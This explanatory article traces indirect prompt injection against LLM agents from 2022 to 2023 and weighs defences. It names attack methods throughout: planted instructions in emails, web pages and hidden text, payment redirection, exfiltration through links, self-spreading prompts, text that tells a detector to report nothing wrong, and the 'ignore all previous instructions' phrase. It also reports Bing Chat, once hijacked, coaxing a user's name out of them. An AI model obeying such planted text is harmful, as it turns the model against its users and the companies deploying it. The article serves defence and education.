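# Indirect prompt injection in business AI agents: the early warnings, the evidence and the effect on adoption

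## How text in an email or web page can redirect an automated workflow

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that continues or answers the text it receives. The attacker doesn't need a password, only a way to put instructions in something the software will read, such as an email, a web page, a shared document or a support ticket. If the attack succeeds, the software follows those instructions as though its owner had given them.

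The harm from an injected instruction depends on what the software can do. A chatbot that only writes text will mostly just write the wrong text. An agent is an LLM that chooses its own steps towards a goal and can call tools, which are functions such as sending an email, querying a database or running a command. Companies also build LLMs into automated workflows, business processes in which the model reads incoming material and acts on it with little or no human review. In both cases, text written by a stranger can cause the software to take an action.

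Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM application follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the person using the application types that text, for example to make a translation app talk like a pirate. In indirect prompt injection, which Kai Greshake and colleagues described in a 2023 paper, the text is inside content the system reads while working, and the user may well be the victim. NIST, the US standards institute, calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking" when it makes an agent take unintended, harmful actions.

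Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, although people often confuse the terms. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its own rules, for example to explain how to make napalm. In *Prompt injection*, a series of posts that began in 2022, the developer Simon Willison (2025) says that prompt injection can occur only when an application joins its developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text. The distinction matters to anyone buying protection, because a filter trained on jailbreaks may catch requests for dangerous recipes but miss an instruction to forward a sales report, which looks harmless unless the filter takes into account whose mailbox it is in. The two overlap somewhat, since attackers can use jailbreaking techniques to get past a defence against injection.

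### One sequence, many authors

A model working for a company receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and text retrieved by its tools, such as emails, search results and database rows. The application joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, which are word fragments that the model handles as numbers. The model predicts a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. This procedure does not by itself give any part of the text authority over another.

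An obvious defence is to put delimiters around the untrusted text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data rather than instructions. An online course made in partnership with OpenAI taught this in 2023. Willison tried it that May and redirected the model with text that left the delimiters intact, which was possible because the model processes delimiters as tokens in the same sequence as everything else.

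Developers of later models introduced formal role tags, which label each stretch of text as system instructions, user message, tool output or the model's own writing, and trained the models to rank them by authority. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) gives the usual order of authority as developer, operator (the company deploying the agent), user and, last, the environment, meaning everything the agent comes across while working. Chu argues that in practice most agents treat text from the environment as though it ranked high. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and considers it the root cause of indirect prompt injection.

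In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied the internal activity of four models to find out why the ranking fails even when the labels are there. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from that activity. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then took messages from 200 real conversations, relabelled users' text as tool output, and ran the classifier again. Because the text still sounded like a user's, the classifier scored it as a user's despite the new label, with average probabilities of 76 to 88%, and never put tool output above 20%.

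The score also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent followed the planted instruction) rose from 2% for the planted texts that scored least like a user to 70% for those that scored most like one. The four models are open and have 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker in the largest commercial systems. Newer models resist injection far better, but Willison (2026), in *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, still advises against any deployment in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

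Even if the model always respected the label on a piece of text, the label would not identify who wrote it. It records only the channel the text came through, so a row from the company's own database and an email from a stranger can both be labeled as tool output.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a similar fault familiar to web developers. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, such as a supplier's name. A visitor who types fragments of SQL instead of a name can then get the database to run them.

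The remedy is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a query with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as the value for the blank. The database fixes the structure of the command before it uses the value, so nothing in the value can become a command, and developers don't have to guess which inputs look malicious.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against relying on this comparison. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that many people experienced in web security assume the two problems are alike and so expect a similar fix. But an LLM has no equivalent of the blank in the query, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can try to detect injection attempts, train models to prefer the real instructions,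 or highlight which part is data. All of these methods add a distinction that the model itself does not make, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

A further difficulty comes from the work rather than the model. A database can store a supplier's name without understanding it, but an LLM is useful because it acts on the meaning of what it reads. Business correspondence is full of legitimate requests, such as to pay by Friday, send the revised contract or use the new delivery address. An agent that ignored them all would be useless, so it has to judge which to follow, and it can make mistakes that a database filling in a blank in a query cannot.

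Blocking known phrases does little to stop prompt injection. David C notes that an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, which helps adaptive attackers, who study a particular defence and change their approach until something works. Researchers described a similar problem, SQL injection, in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when databases sat behind a great many websites. SQL injection had a complete technical fix, which prompt injection lacks, but it still took a decade of breaches to bring in safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of attacks as companies put generative AI into most of their applications.

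### A payment, step by step

A manufacturer might use an agent to process its supplier invoices. When a supplier sends an email, the agent reads it, looks up the supplier's account, drafts a payment for a clerk to release, and sends the supplier a short reply.

| Step | Text that enters | Access the agent uses | What outside text could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Message and invoice, written outside the company | The accounts mailbox | What the agent takes its task to be |
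| Look up the account | The supplier's record, from the company's database | All supplier records | Which record it opens, and whether it compares the invoice with that record |
| Draft the payment | Nothing new | Write access to the accounting system | Payee, amount, date, and the note that explains the draft to the clerk |
| Reply | Nothing new | Permission to send email | Which company information leaves in the reply |

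An email the agent read earlier can redirect a payment when the agent drafts it, even though no new outside text arrives at that step. The email is still in the sequence, a few thousand tokens back, and the model uses the whole sequence each time it generates text. A check applied only to the drafting step could miss the problem, because the request is well formed and comes from an authorised program.

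An email that states false bank details is ordinary invoice fraud, which also fools people. Companies guard against it by comparing the details with those on file. An injected instruction can interfere with that check, because the agent's procedure is often text in the same input sequence as the email. If the agent follows the injected instruction, it may skip the comparison or report that it found no discrepancy. Security researchers call this kind of attack zero-click because the victim only has to use the system normally, without opening a suspicious attachment or clicking a link.

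Afterwards, the records look ordinary. The agent used its own credentials, opened a mailbox it opens every day, queried a database it is allowed to query, and produced its usual kind of draft. No login failed and no malware ran. Chu argues in a survey that harm to agent systems can result from a combination of authorised actions, none of which is at fault on its own, but does not test this on a payment workflow.

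The closest experiment concerns shopping and similar choices. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a product's provider plant instructions in content about the product. An assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5 then read that content while advising simulated users. The provider gained no permissions, saw no private data and altered no facts about the products, so the assistant's advice could stay on topic, accurate and within its normal permissions while serving the provider. The simulated users chose the provider's product more often in all 18 combinations of setting and user model. Processing payments differs from advising simulated shoppers, but an auditor would face much the same problem, because each step would pass inspection even though its purpose had changed.

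Better logging helps somewhat. David C suggests recording the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, and watching for failed calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right. An investigator could then find the planted text in the recorded input. But someone has to suspect the payment first, and that may not happen until the real supplier reports that it hasn't been paid.

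### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy", long before LLMs. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked whether the compiler could write there, but not on whose behalf it was writing.

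A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. Hardy traced the fault to the fact that the compiler got authority from both the company and the user and could not keep the two apart. A list of forbidden file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. Hardy preferred what he called capabilities, which both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user without that right would have no capability to give the compiler.

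The payment agent fits the description closely. The supplier cannot open the accounting system, but the agent can, and the supplier's words influence what it does there. David C considers the confused deputy a better model of prompt injection than SQL injection, but adds that an LLM is "inherently confusable", whereas engineers can repair a classical confused deputy. David C therefore advises limiting what the deputy can do, and repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that an LLM processing a party's text should drop to that party's privileges. Applied strictly, this rule would let an agent that has read the supplier's email do only what the supplier could do, which is to submit an invoice and wait. That would be safe, but the agent could no longer make payments. For systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that an LLM may be the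 wrong choice.

### The lethal trifecta

Another way to assess the danger is by the combination of capabilities an agent has. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) lists access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text, image or file that someone outside the organisation could have written or altered. An agent with all three is open to data exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it.

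The payment agent has all three: it can read every supplier's record, it receives email from outside, and it can reply. A planted instruction could therefore make it copy another supplier's prices or bank details into a reply that looks routine. If the company removes the agent's permission to send email, and every other way of sending data out, this theft is impossible even if the model treats the planted instruction as genuine.

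The payment is still exposed, because money can be sent to the wrong account without any data leaving by email. Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only exfiltration, and he welcomed a broader rule that Meta published in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". It says that within one session an agent should have at most two of these: untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the power to change state (which includes drafting a payment) or communicate externally.

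Willison then pointed out that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data, a combination Meta had marked as safe. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule covers access to any system that matters, private or not, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security called both schemes helpful heuristics but said research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present.

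The dispute changes little for the payment agent, which has all three of Meta's properties even after it loses its email permission. Under the rule, it may not run unattended. Each payment needs a person's approval or some other reliable check before it goes through.

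## The first warnings, in 2022, when models mostly produced text

Voice assistants had a similar weakness years earlier. An assistant such as Amazon's Alexa waited for an activation word and then acted on whatever followed, without checking who was speaking. In June 2014 an actor in a Microsoft television advert gave an Xbox a voice command, and viewers' consoles responded. In January 2017 a news anchor repeated the words of a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa, which triggered dollhouse orders from viewers' devices. Much as in the confused deputy problem, these assistants used the owner's authority to carry out commands from anyone within earshot, or even from a television. The risk depended on the device, since some assistants did little more than play music while others could open gates or read out private information.

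### A private report in May

OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020 and sold access to it through an API, which let other companies' software send the model text and get text back. In January 2022 it released InstructGPT, a set of models trained to follow written instructions. That spring Preamble, an AI security start-up, was testing how GPT-3 sorted text into categories. In Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), chief executive Jeremy McHugh describes an early test in which the model had to mark a list of sentences true or false. The testers added a line asking it to mark a sentence about a banana false, and it did.

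According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company first emailed OpenAI on 3 May, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. An older copy of the page adds that Preamble sent more examples on 4 May and suggested ways to reduce the risk on 19 May. In a patent application, McHugh called the flaw "command injection", after an older type of software attack. Preamble kept its methods private and filed for patents on defences, including one that would mark each token as trusted or untrusted.

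The flaw first appeared in public on 5 September 2022, in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). The paper described "a major security vulnerability" in GPT-3 and mentioned a report to OpenAI. Preamble funded the work and employed seven of the eight authors. The researchers wrote 40 classification prompts, each with a planted line naming a wrong answer, and compared the models' output with and without that line.

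Their evidence on GPT-3 itself is thin, consisting mainly of a screenshot in which the model rated the planted answer nearly 14 percentage points more likely than the right one. Their success rates are for three older, smaller models: 42.5% for BERT, and 67.5% for both RoBERTa and ALBERT. Those models fill in a missing word and were not trained to follow instructions, so they may have chosen the planted word partly because it was nearby. A second result is more useful for automated workflows. They compared the outputs from before and after the attack using standard measures of text similarity. Most of the measures rated the outputs as close matches because only a word or so had changed, so a company relying on such measures could miss a reversed decision.

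### Goodside's demonstration and Willison's name for it

Few people outside the field noticed the paper. About a week later Riley Goodside, a data scientist at the writing-software company Copy.ai, posted a demonstration on Twitter that anyone could understand. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence told the model to ignore its directions and produce a taunt instead, and GPT-3 produced the taunt. Goodside then added a long warning that the text might contain tricks, but got the same result. (The tweet carries the date 12 September, while Willison's post of that day puts it "yesterday", probably because of time zones.)

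Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued on 12 September that using planted text to override a model's instructions was a security exploit, and named it prompt injection. Companies were already building products on GPT-3 by writing an instruction and pasting a customer's text after it, the same practice that had led to SQL injection. Willison also found that a planted request could make GPT-3 print the developer's instructions, which he expected start-ups to treat as trade secrets.

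At that point Willison hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query. Niel Thiart pointed out that one of OpenAI's models, built for editing text, already had separate fields for the instruction and the input, but instructions planted in the input field still worked. Goodside suggested wrapping the untrusted text in quotation marks inside a fixed format, and Brian Mastenbrook found an attack that seemed to get past that too. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to the post saying that truly separating instructions from input looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were built.

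### The Remoteli.io bot

On 15 September, three days after Willison's post, Twitter users took over a bot run by Remoteli.io, a site that collects remote job listings. The bot used GPT-3 to reply automatically to tweets about remote work, so people mentioned remote work and then added their own instructions. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reports that hundreds of people tried this before the bot shut down. According to The Register's *GPT-3 'prompt injection' attack causes bot bad manners* (2022), the bot's owners took it offline to stop the attacks.

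The bot accepted responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster and accused a US senator of being a serial killer. Users also got it to reveal the company's instruction, which The Decoder reported was to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work, in the "we" form. When a user asked for a threat against the president, the bot combined that instruction with the user's and replied that "we" would overthrow him if he did not support remote work.

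Taking part required no technical skill. During the attack, Parecki (2022), who works on identity standards, asked why all the tweets opened with the same words about remote jobs. Willison replied that people were mostly copying and pasting from one another, and that he wasn't sure the opening had ever been necessary. Another user thought it triggered the bot.

This was the first public case of an automated business process being redirected by prompt injection. The bot only posted promotional replies, but it posted them under the company's name, without anyone reading them first, in response to text that strangers controlled. The attackers addressed the bot themselves, so the case is closer to direct injection than to the hidden instructions that researchers turned to in 2023.

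The attack caused only embarrassment because, as far as public reports show, the bot could do nothing but post on Twitter. It had no customer records to disclose and could not make payments, and its only known secret was its short instruction. Willison told Ars Technica that the damage from such an exploit varies, and that it probably doesn't matter if only the tool's user sees the output. In a retrospective for a company that sells protection against the flaw, McHugh likewise acknowledged that in 2022 it "did not pose a critical threat to AI customers", since models had no access to company databases and could not control a computer.

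### Why Willison distrusted the proposed fixes

After the bot, Willison's amusement turned to "genuine concern". In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, published on 16 September, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no reliable answer to this one. No number of tests can prove that a language model will resist every possible wording. Attackers can use any human language and don't have to be programmers. A prompt that resists attack on one version of a model may fail on the next, so developers have to start the defensive work again with each upgrade.

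The software engineer known as Glyph gave a reason why experience with older injection attacks helped so little. Defences against those attacks correct mistakes in syntax, the formal rules of a programming language. A planted instruction breaks no such rules, because ordinary language has no formal boundary between a command and text to translate.

Many people proposed having a model inspect the incoming text or the outgoing answer, or moving the developer's instruction to the end of the prompt. Willison (2022) rejected all three ideas on 17 September in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*. A model that looks for attacks has to read the attacker's text, so it can be attacked too. Marco Buono had already written an example that told the detector to report that nothing was wrong. Filters also block innocent text. Web forums once stripped out anything resembling HTML, the code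 that web pages are written in, which made it impossible to discuss HTML. Similarly, a translation service that blocked suspicious instructions would refuse to translate an article about prompt injection.

Willison's main objection was that a defence that works 99% of the time is inadequate for security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. This is most convincing where attackers can easily make many attempts and one success does serious harm. He accepted that 95% might be enough for some applications, and that developers might have to "learn to live with it". He said they could have a person approve dangerous actions, and should think twice about a system that tweets its answers or passes them to a programming language interpreter. In the week the problem got its name, he was already suggesting that some systems perhaps should not be built at all until there was a robust solution.

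Others were less worried. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) accepted the parallel with SQL injection but found prompt injection much funnier so far. One reader argued that prompt injection was far less serious because it affected only the attacker's own session, while SQL injection can affect everyone whose data is in the database. That was a fair description of a private translation tool, but the Remoteli.io bot's output had already reached other people.

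In *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks against AI Systems* (2022), a post on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier called prompt injection an interesting attack that he had not previously considered. One reader compared it in the comments to Microsoft Word macros, small programs inside documents that can run when someone opens the file. David Leppik replied that Word users can at least turn macros off. He also suggested that a detector that answers only yes or no might be easier to train to be honest than one that writes sentences. It would be harder to get a false explanation from such a detector, but the detector would still have to read the attacker's text.

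Two other responses considered how companies might use the technology. Pixel Envy's *Prompt Injection Attacks Against GPT-3* compared the attacks to social engineering, in which a caller persuades a call-centre worker to give away a customer's details. Call centres train their staff to resist this, and the writer expected more such attacks if companies handed the work to prompt-based systems. In AI Weirdness' *ignore all previous instructions*, Janelle Shane built a chatbot to advertise an imaginary glue and easily got it to disparage the product. Shane concluded that the only sure protection was not to build the chatbot. Gizmodo asked OpenAI about the problem but did not immediately get a response.

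### Who was first

Prompt injection was already in the news when Preamble published its account of the May report on 22 September, though Jonathan Rodriguez Cefalu of Preamble said in a comment on Schneier's blog late on 23 September that he was releasing it "today". Companies often report a flaw privately so that the vendor can fix it before attackers find out, but GPT-3 still followed planted instructions when Goodside tried it four months after Preamble's report.

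Preamble has an interest in being credited with the discovery. It sells AI security products and sought patents on defences, and McHugh's retrospective uses the discovery to promote the company. The May dates come from Preamble's own account and the emails it published. The paper is firmer evidence, because Branch and colleagues submitted it on 5 September, about a week before Goodside's tweet, and mentioned the report to OpenAI in it. On this evidence, Preamble has the earliest documented claim to the discovery and was the first to publish. Someone else may have noticed the same behaviour earlier without thinking it important.

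Goodside made the problem widely known, and early press reports also credited him with discovering it. Slashdot's *Twitter Pranksters Derail GPT-3 Bot With Newly Discovered 'Prompt Injection' Hack* preserves Ars Technica's original statement that Goodside had discovered it. Ars Technica later changed this to credit Preamble's paper.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection", as McHugh acknowledges. Branch and colleagues had already called their planted line an "injection", and Willison considered "prompt injection" the obvious name, so others could easily have come up with it too. A 2025 Economist article, quoted in Willison's *Why AI systems might never be secure* (2025), said that he "and others independently coined the term", but the quoted passage doesn't name the others.

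### Advice to companies at the end of the year

In November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) distinguished two aims that the Remoteli.io pranksters had mixed together: goal hijacking, which makes the model do a different task, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal its instructions. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, they described a tool for assembling attacks from interchangeable parts and showed that simple handwritten inputs could achieve both aims against GPT-3. According to a summary from their company, they had more success against more capable models, so in 2022 a business could not expect an upgrade to solve the problem.

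In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, published by the security consultancy NCC Group on 5 December, Selvi (2022) tried six wordings of Goodside's attack on GPT-3, and four worked. Selvi also showed that the flaw was not limited to models that follow instructions. If a developer teaches a model a task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, an attacker can redirect the model by adding false examples. This weakens McHugh's later argument that training models to obey instructions made prompt injection possible, although that training probably made attacks easier to write.

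In Selvi's most worrying example, a model checked posts for hate speech and answered yes or no. When a threatening post included its own verdict, the model answered "no". That answer was only one word of text, but software acting on it would publish the post.

Selvi advised companies still evaluating prompt-based models to wait for a good countermeasure. In the meantime, they could keep using models fine-tuned for a single task, which means given extra training on examples of it. Selvi advised companies already using prompt-based models to combine several defences. One was a preliminary check that gives the model the user's text and an instruction to return a random code. If the model returns anything else, the text has interfered with the instruction, and the system rejects the text. Selvi also recommended restricting the length and format of inputs, blocking certain words, checking outputs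 and monitoring accounts.

Selvi conceded that an attacker might find text that passes the preliminary check and still redirects the real task, but thought that combining enough layers would make a harmful attack nearly impossible in practice. Willison wanted a guarantee. Selvi's approach suits a form that asks for a phone number, where the software can reject everything except digits and a few symbols. It is much harder to apply to an agent that reads suppliers' emails, which have no fixed length or format.

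## The 2023 warnings about assistants and autonomous agents

The big technology companies went ahead without the countermeasure that Selvi hoped for. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Over the next few months, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and announced Copilot assistants for its office software, Google introduced a rival chatbot called Bard, and OpenAI opened ChatGPT to plugins, which let it use other companies' services. Such products could read search results, web pages or email. An attacker could now leave instructions where somebody else's assistant would read them, instead of having to find a bot that took messages from the public, as the Remoteli.io pranksters had done.

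### Retrieved text as a stranger's program

Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave indirect prompt injection its name in *Not what you've signed up for*, which they posted in February 2023 and revised in May. They dropped the assumption, made in most earlier work on prompt injection, that the attacker was the person typing.

Other researchers had already compared an LLM to a computer that runs programs written in ordinary language. If a prompt is a program, then anything an application adds to the prompt becomes part of the program, including a web page the model has fetched. Greshake and colleagues concluded that processing untrusted retrieved text is analogous to executing arbitrary code. In conventional security, arbitrary code execution is among the most serious kinds of flaw because it lets an attacker run any program on someone else's machine.

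The writer Gwern Branwen had made the same point before the paper came out. Greshake, in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, an essay of 21 March 2023, quotes Branwen's remark that an application which retrieves text is downloading "random new unsigned blobs of code from the internet" and running them with full privileges. (Unsigned code is code that no known publisher has vouched for.)

The analogy is limited because a computer executes a valid program exactly, while a model may ignore a planted instruction or carry it out badly. The model can also use only the tools that the application provides, so the analogy fits agents best.

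### How the planted text arrives

An attacker can leave text where a system will find it, for example on a website, in a social media post, a public code repository or a document that a company's assistant searches. The attacker might use ordinary search-engine tricks to push the page up the results. Greshake points out in his essay that the attacker doesn't need to own the page, because anyone can comment on somebody else's.

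Attackers can target a specific person by emailing them a malicious prompt. Greshake and colleagues mentioned personal assistants and email programs with built-in LLMs as possible targets, along with automated spam detection, which has to read a message to reject it. Attackers can also trick users into copying a passage containing the prompt from a website and pasting it into a chatbot.

The injected text does not have to be visible to a person. The researchers hid instructions in parts of a web page that browsers do not display, encoded them to look like gibberish, and used a short instruction to make a model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They also had some success with images, though only on a small model. Greshake wrote in his essay that an attacker needed to control less than 2% of the input.

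### Six kinds of harm and the systems tested

Greshake and colleagues classified attacks by the harm done because they expected particular techniques to go out of date soon. They tried the attacks on Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and on test applications of their own. They built these applications on GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model and gave them tools for reading and sending email, looking up contacts, storing notes and searching.

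| Harm | What the researchers got a system to do | System |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Coax a user into giving a real name, then offer a link that would carry it to the attacker | Bing Chat and a test application |
| Fraud | Announce a fake gift-card prize to get the user's account details | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Recommend malicious links | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Email the planted text to the user's contacts | Test application |
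| Intrusion | Fetch new orders from a mock attacker's server, or pick up planted text again from stored notes | Test application |
| Intrusion | Alter suggested code | GitHub Copilot |
| Manipulated content | Summarise sources wrongly, shun The New York Times, deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
| Loss of availability | Time out, or return links with no answer | Bing Chat |

In one session, a researcher playing the user asked Bing Chat about the next day's weather. After answering, the chatbot turned to the user's plans and work, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked about pen names. Once it had a name, it put it in a link and urged the user to click. The planted text instructed the chatbot to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but did not supply any topics or techniques. An attacker could apparently state a goal and leave the model to work out how to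 achieve it.

Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it let through the same kind of text from a web page, evidently because its filter checked only what users typed and what the chatbot answered. Planted instructions tended to last for the whole conversation. After the researchers told Bing Chat to avoid The New York Times, it searched for evidence against the newspaper. In one session, it cited an article about the paper losing its Twitter verification badge as proof that the paper had lost its credibility.

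The attack on Copilot was weaker. It worked in small examples but was much less effective when the researchers planted the text in a larger application, because Copilot passes only selected snippets of code to the model.

### What a qualitative demonstration can establish

Greshake and colleagues reported no attack success rates. Measuring them would have required repeating each attack with many wordings and many kinds of user request, which they left for later work. They also did not test whether people would believe the manipulated answers, and they admitted that some were blatant. Microsoft could change Bing Chat at any time, so nobody could be sure of reproducing the results exactly.

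The researchers planted nothing on the public web, to avoid harming other users. They tested Bing Chat with files on their own computers, which the chatbot read through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. In the test applications, every tool returned prepared content, and nothing could contact a real system. The researchers had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, the products closest to the assistants they were worried about.

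The evidence was strongest for a manipulated chatbot deceiving its user, which was demonstrated in a popular product. The email, memory and remote-control attacks, which matter more for automated workflows, were shown to work only in mock-ups. A company reading the paper in 2023 could learn that such attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed against a product it might buy.

The attacks do not appear to have been hard to carry out. They often worked as first written, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in to show how little polish was needed. In *Compromising LLMs*, a short note on the team's talk at the Black Hat security conference that August, Willison (2023) called the paper the most thorough review of prompt injection attacks he had seen.

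### Forecasts that later evidence can check

Greshake and colleagues focused on applications that contain an LLM, which they treated as a step towards autonomous agents. They warned of intrusions into "future automated systems that run with little oversight" and named email programs that send messages automatically as a likely target. Four of their forecasts are specific enough to compare with later events.

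1. **Email assistants will leak data with no human involved.** They expected attacks on assistants that can read email, access personal data and send messages. Their own data-theft demonstration still relied on a user who gave a name and clicked a link. A confirmed case would be a product in real use that sent out private data after merely processing a message.
2. **Instructions will spread themselves.** An infected assistant would email the planted text to other people, whose assistants would read it and do the same. Applications that share a memory could also infect one another. The researchers had shown a single assistant forwarding the text in a mock-up.
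3. **Planted text will persist through memory.** In their test an assistant saved part of the attack in its notes. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation, and then the attack took hold again. The open question was whether this would happen in products with real long-term memory.
4. **Harm will widen as autonomy grows.** They called the danger to company systems "a risk that can only be amplified with autonomous systems", and suggested that attacks might spread from agent to agent or deceive a model assigned to supervise the others.

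None of these forecasts included a date or a probability. The one about autonomy is hard to get wrong, since almost any fault does more damage in a system with more power. The other three can be checked against what happens in real products.

### From research to a commercial objection

In his March essay for a general audience, Greshake wrote that "we cannot deploy the current crop of LLMs safely". He called indirect injection "a severe threat to the commercial utility of LLMs", an early version of the claim that it hinders adoption. He accepted that very few people depended on the technology yet, and did not think LLMs were doomed. He wanted companies to wait for robust defences before integrating them into everything.

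Greshake argued against relying on filters by citing Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. If text is a program for an LLM, then no filter can recognise every malicious text. But the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, and a real model accepts a limited amount of text, so the theorem doesn't prove that a perfect filter is impossible. Greshake's practical argument is stronger. An attacker can encode or encrypt a passage so that a filter needs roughly the abilities of the model it protects to interpret it, and a filter that capable might also follow the instructions in the passage.

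Greshake also raised the objection that engineers routinely handle undecidable problems by focusing on the programs people actually write. This approach works less well against an attacker, who deliberately picks the cases that a defence handles badly.

OpenAI was more hopeful. Its documentation for ChatML, its format for role tags, described an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections. Greshake doubted that role tags would fully protect even models trained with them from the start.

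The new assistants alarmed other computer scientists. In MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (3 April 2023), Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich predicted "pretty much a disaster from a security and privacy perspective". Arvind Narayanan of Princeton had added a line in white text to his online biography asking Bing to mention a cow. He later got a generated biography that described it as unfortunate that none of his awards were for his work with cows. He was surprised that companies were fixing such flaws one at a time instead of studying the problem in advance.

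Microsoft told MIT Technology Review that it was working with its developers to monitor how people might misuse its products, but Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led its AI security work, said there was "no silver bullet at this point". Google and OpenAI declined to comment on how they were fixing the problem.

### Willison on assistants with access to email

People had used prompt injection for pranks in 2022, but in April 2023 Willison wrote that it "turns from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability" once developers give a model tools.

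Willison's main example was a prototype voice assistant, built by the developer Justin Alvey, that could search Alvey's email and send replies. Willison asked what it would do if it received an email with instructions to forward the most interesting recent emails to a stranger and then delete the evidence. He didn't test this attack on the prototype, but saw nothing in the usual design of such assistants that would stop it.

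Willison had a working demonstration with ChatGPT plugins. He had written a plugin that let ChatGPT query a user's database. If the same user also installed an email plugin, an instruction planted in a message could make ChatGPT look up customer records and put them in a link. Clicking the link would send the records to the attacker, even if neither plugin was faulty. Willison worried most about the growing number of such combinations, which no single developer could check, a concern that later became part of the lethal trifecta.

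In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, published on 25 April, Willison (2023) called prompt injection "an enormous roadblock" to deploying and using assistants safely, though he said that he and everyone else wanted an assistant. The best defence available was to ask the user to approve each risky action, but he expected this to fail because people want an assistant to spare them tedious work and would learn to click "OK" without reading if it kept asking for permission.

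Willison then described the limits a safe assistant would need. A model exposed to untrusted content should not be able to take actions that an attacker could abuse. If it might also see private data, it should produce no links or images pointing to outside addresses, and should contact only services that could be trusted not to leak the data. These rules, he wrote, "would appear to rule out most of the things we want to build". He proposed splitting the work between two models to recover some of the lost usefulness, but called this solution "pretty bad".

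The people building agent software heard these arguments early. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*, set out the problem on 2 May at a webinar organised by LangChain, whose software library many developers used to connect models to tools. Staff from Nvidia also took part.

### Germany's warning of 18 July

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued a formal cybersecurity warning, *Indirect Prompt Injections*, on 18 July 2023 and an English translation a few days later. The agency traced the flaw to the mixing of data and instructions and called it an "intrinsic weakness of the current technology".

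BSI cited the February paper, and CISPA, the German research centre where several of the paper's authors worked, says the research helped prompt the agency to act. The warning was therefore not an independent discovery, but BSI did partially reproduce the examples it listed and judged them credible.

In BSI's examples, an attacker could make a chatbot with plugins summarise the user's recent emails and extract information, or publish private source code. BSI also described an autonomous agent running in a Docker container, which is meant to isolate software from the rest of the computer. An attacker could break out of the container and gain full administrative control of the machine. BSI warned that the potential impact grows when a system can independently take actions with critical consequences.

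The agency said the effort an attack required and its impact depended on how the model was used, and recommended a risk analysis for each use. It advised excluding insecure sources or having a person authorise critical actions, giving the model as few tools as the job needs, and making the model's actions reversible or confining them to a sandbox. OpenAI had given developers similar advice on 13 June, telling them to use only trusted tools and to have users confirm actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

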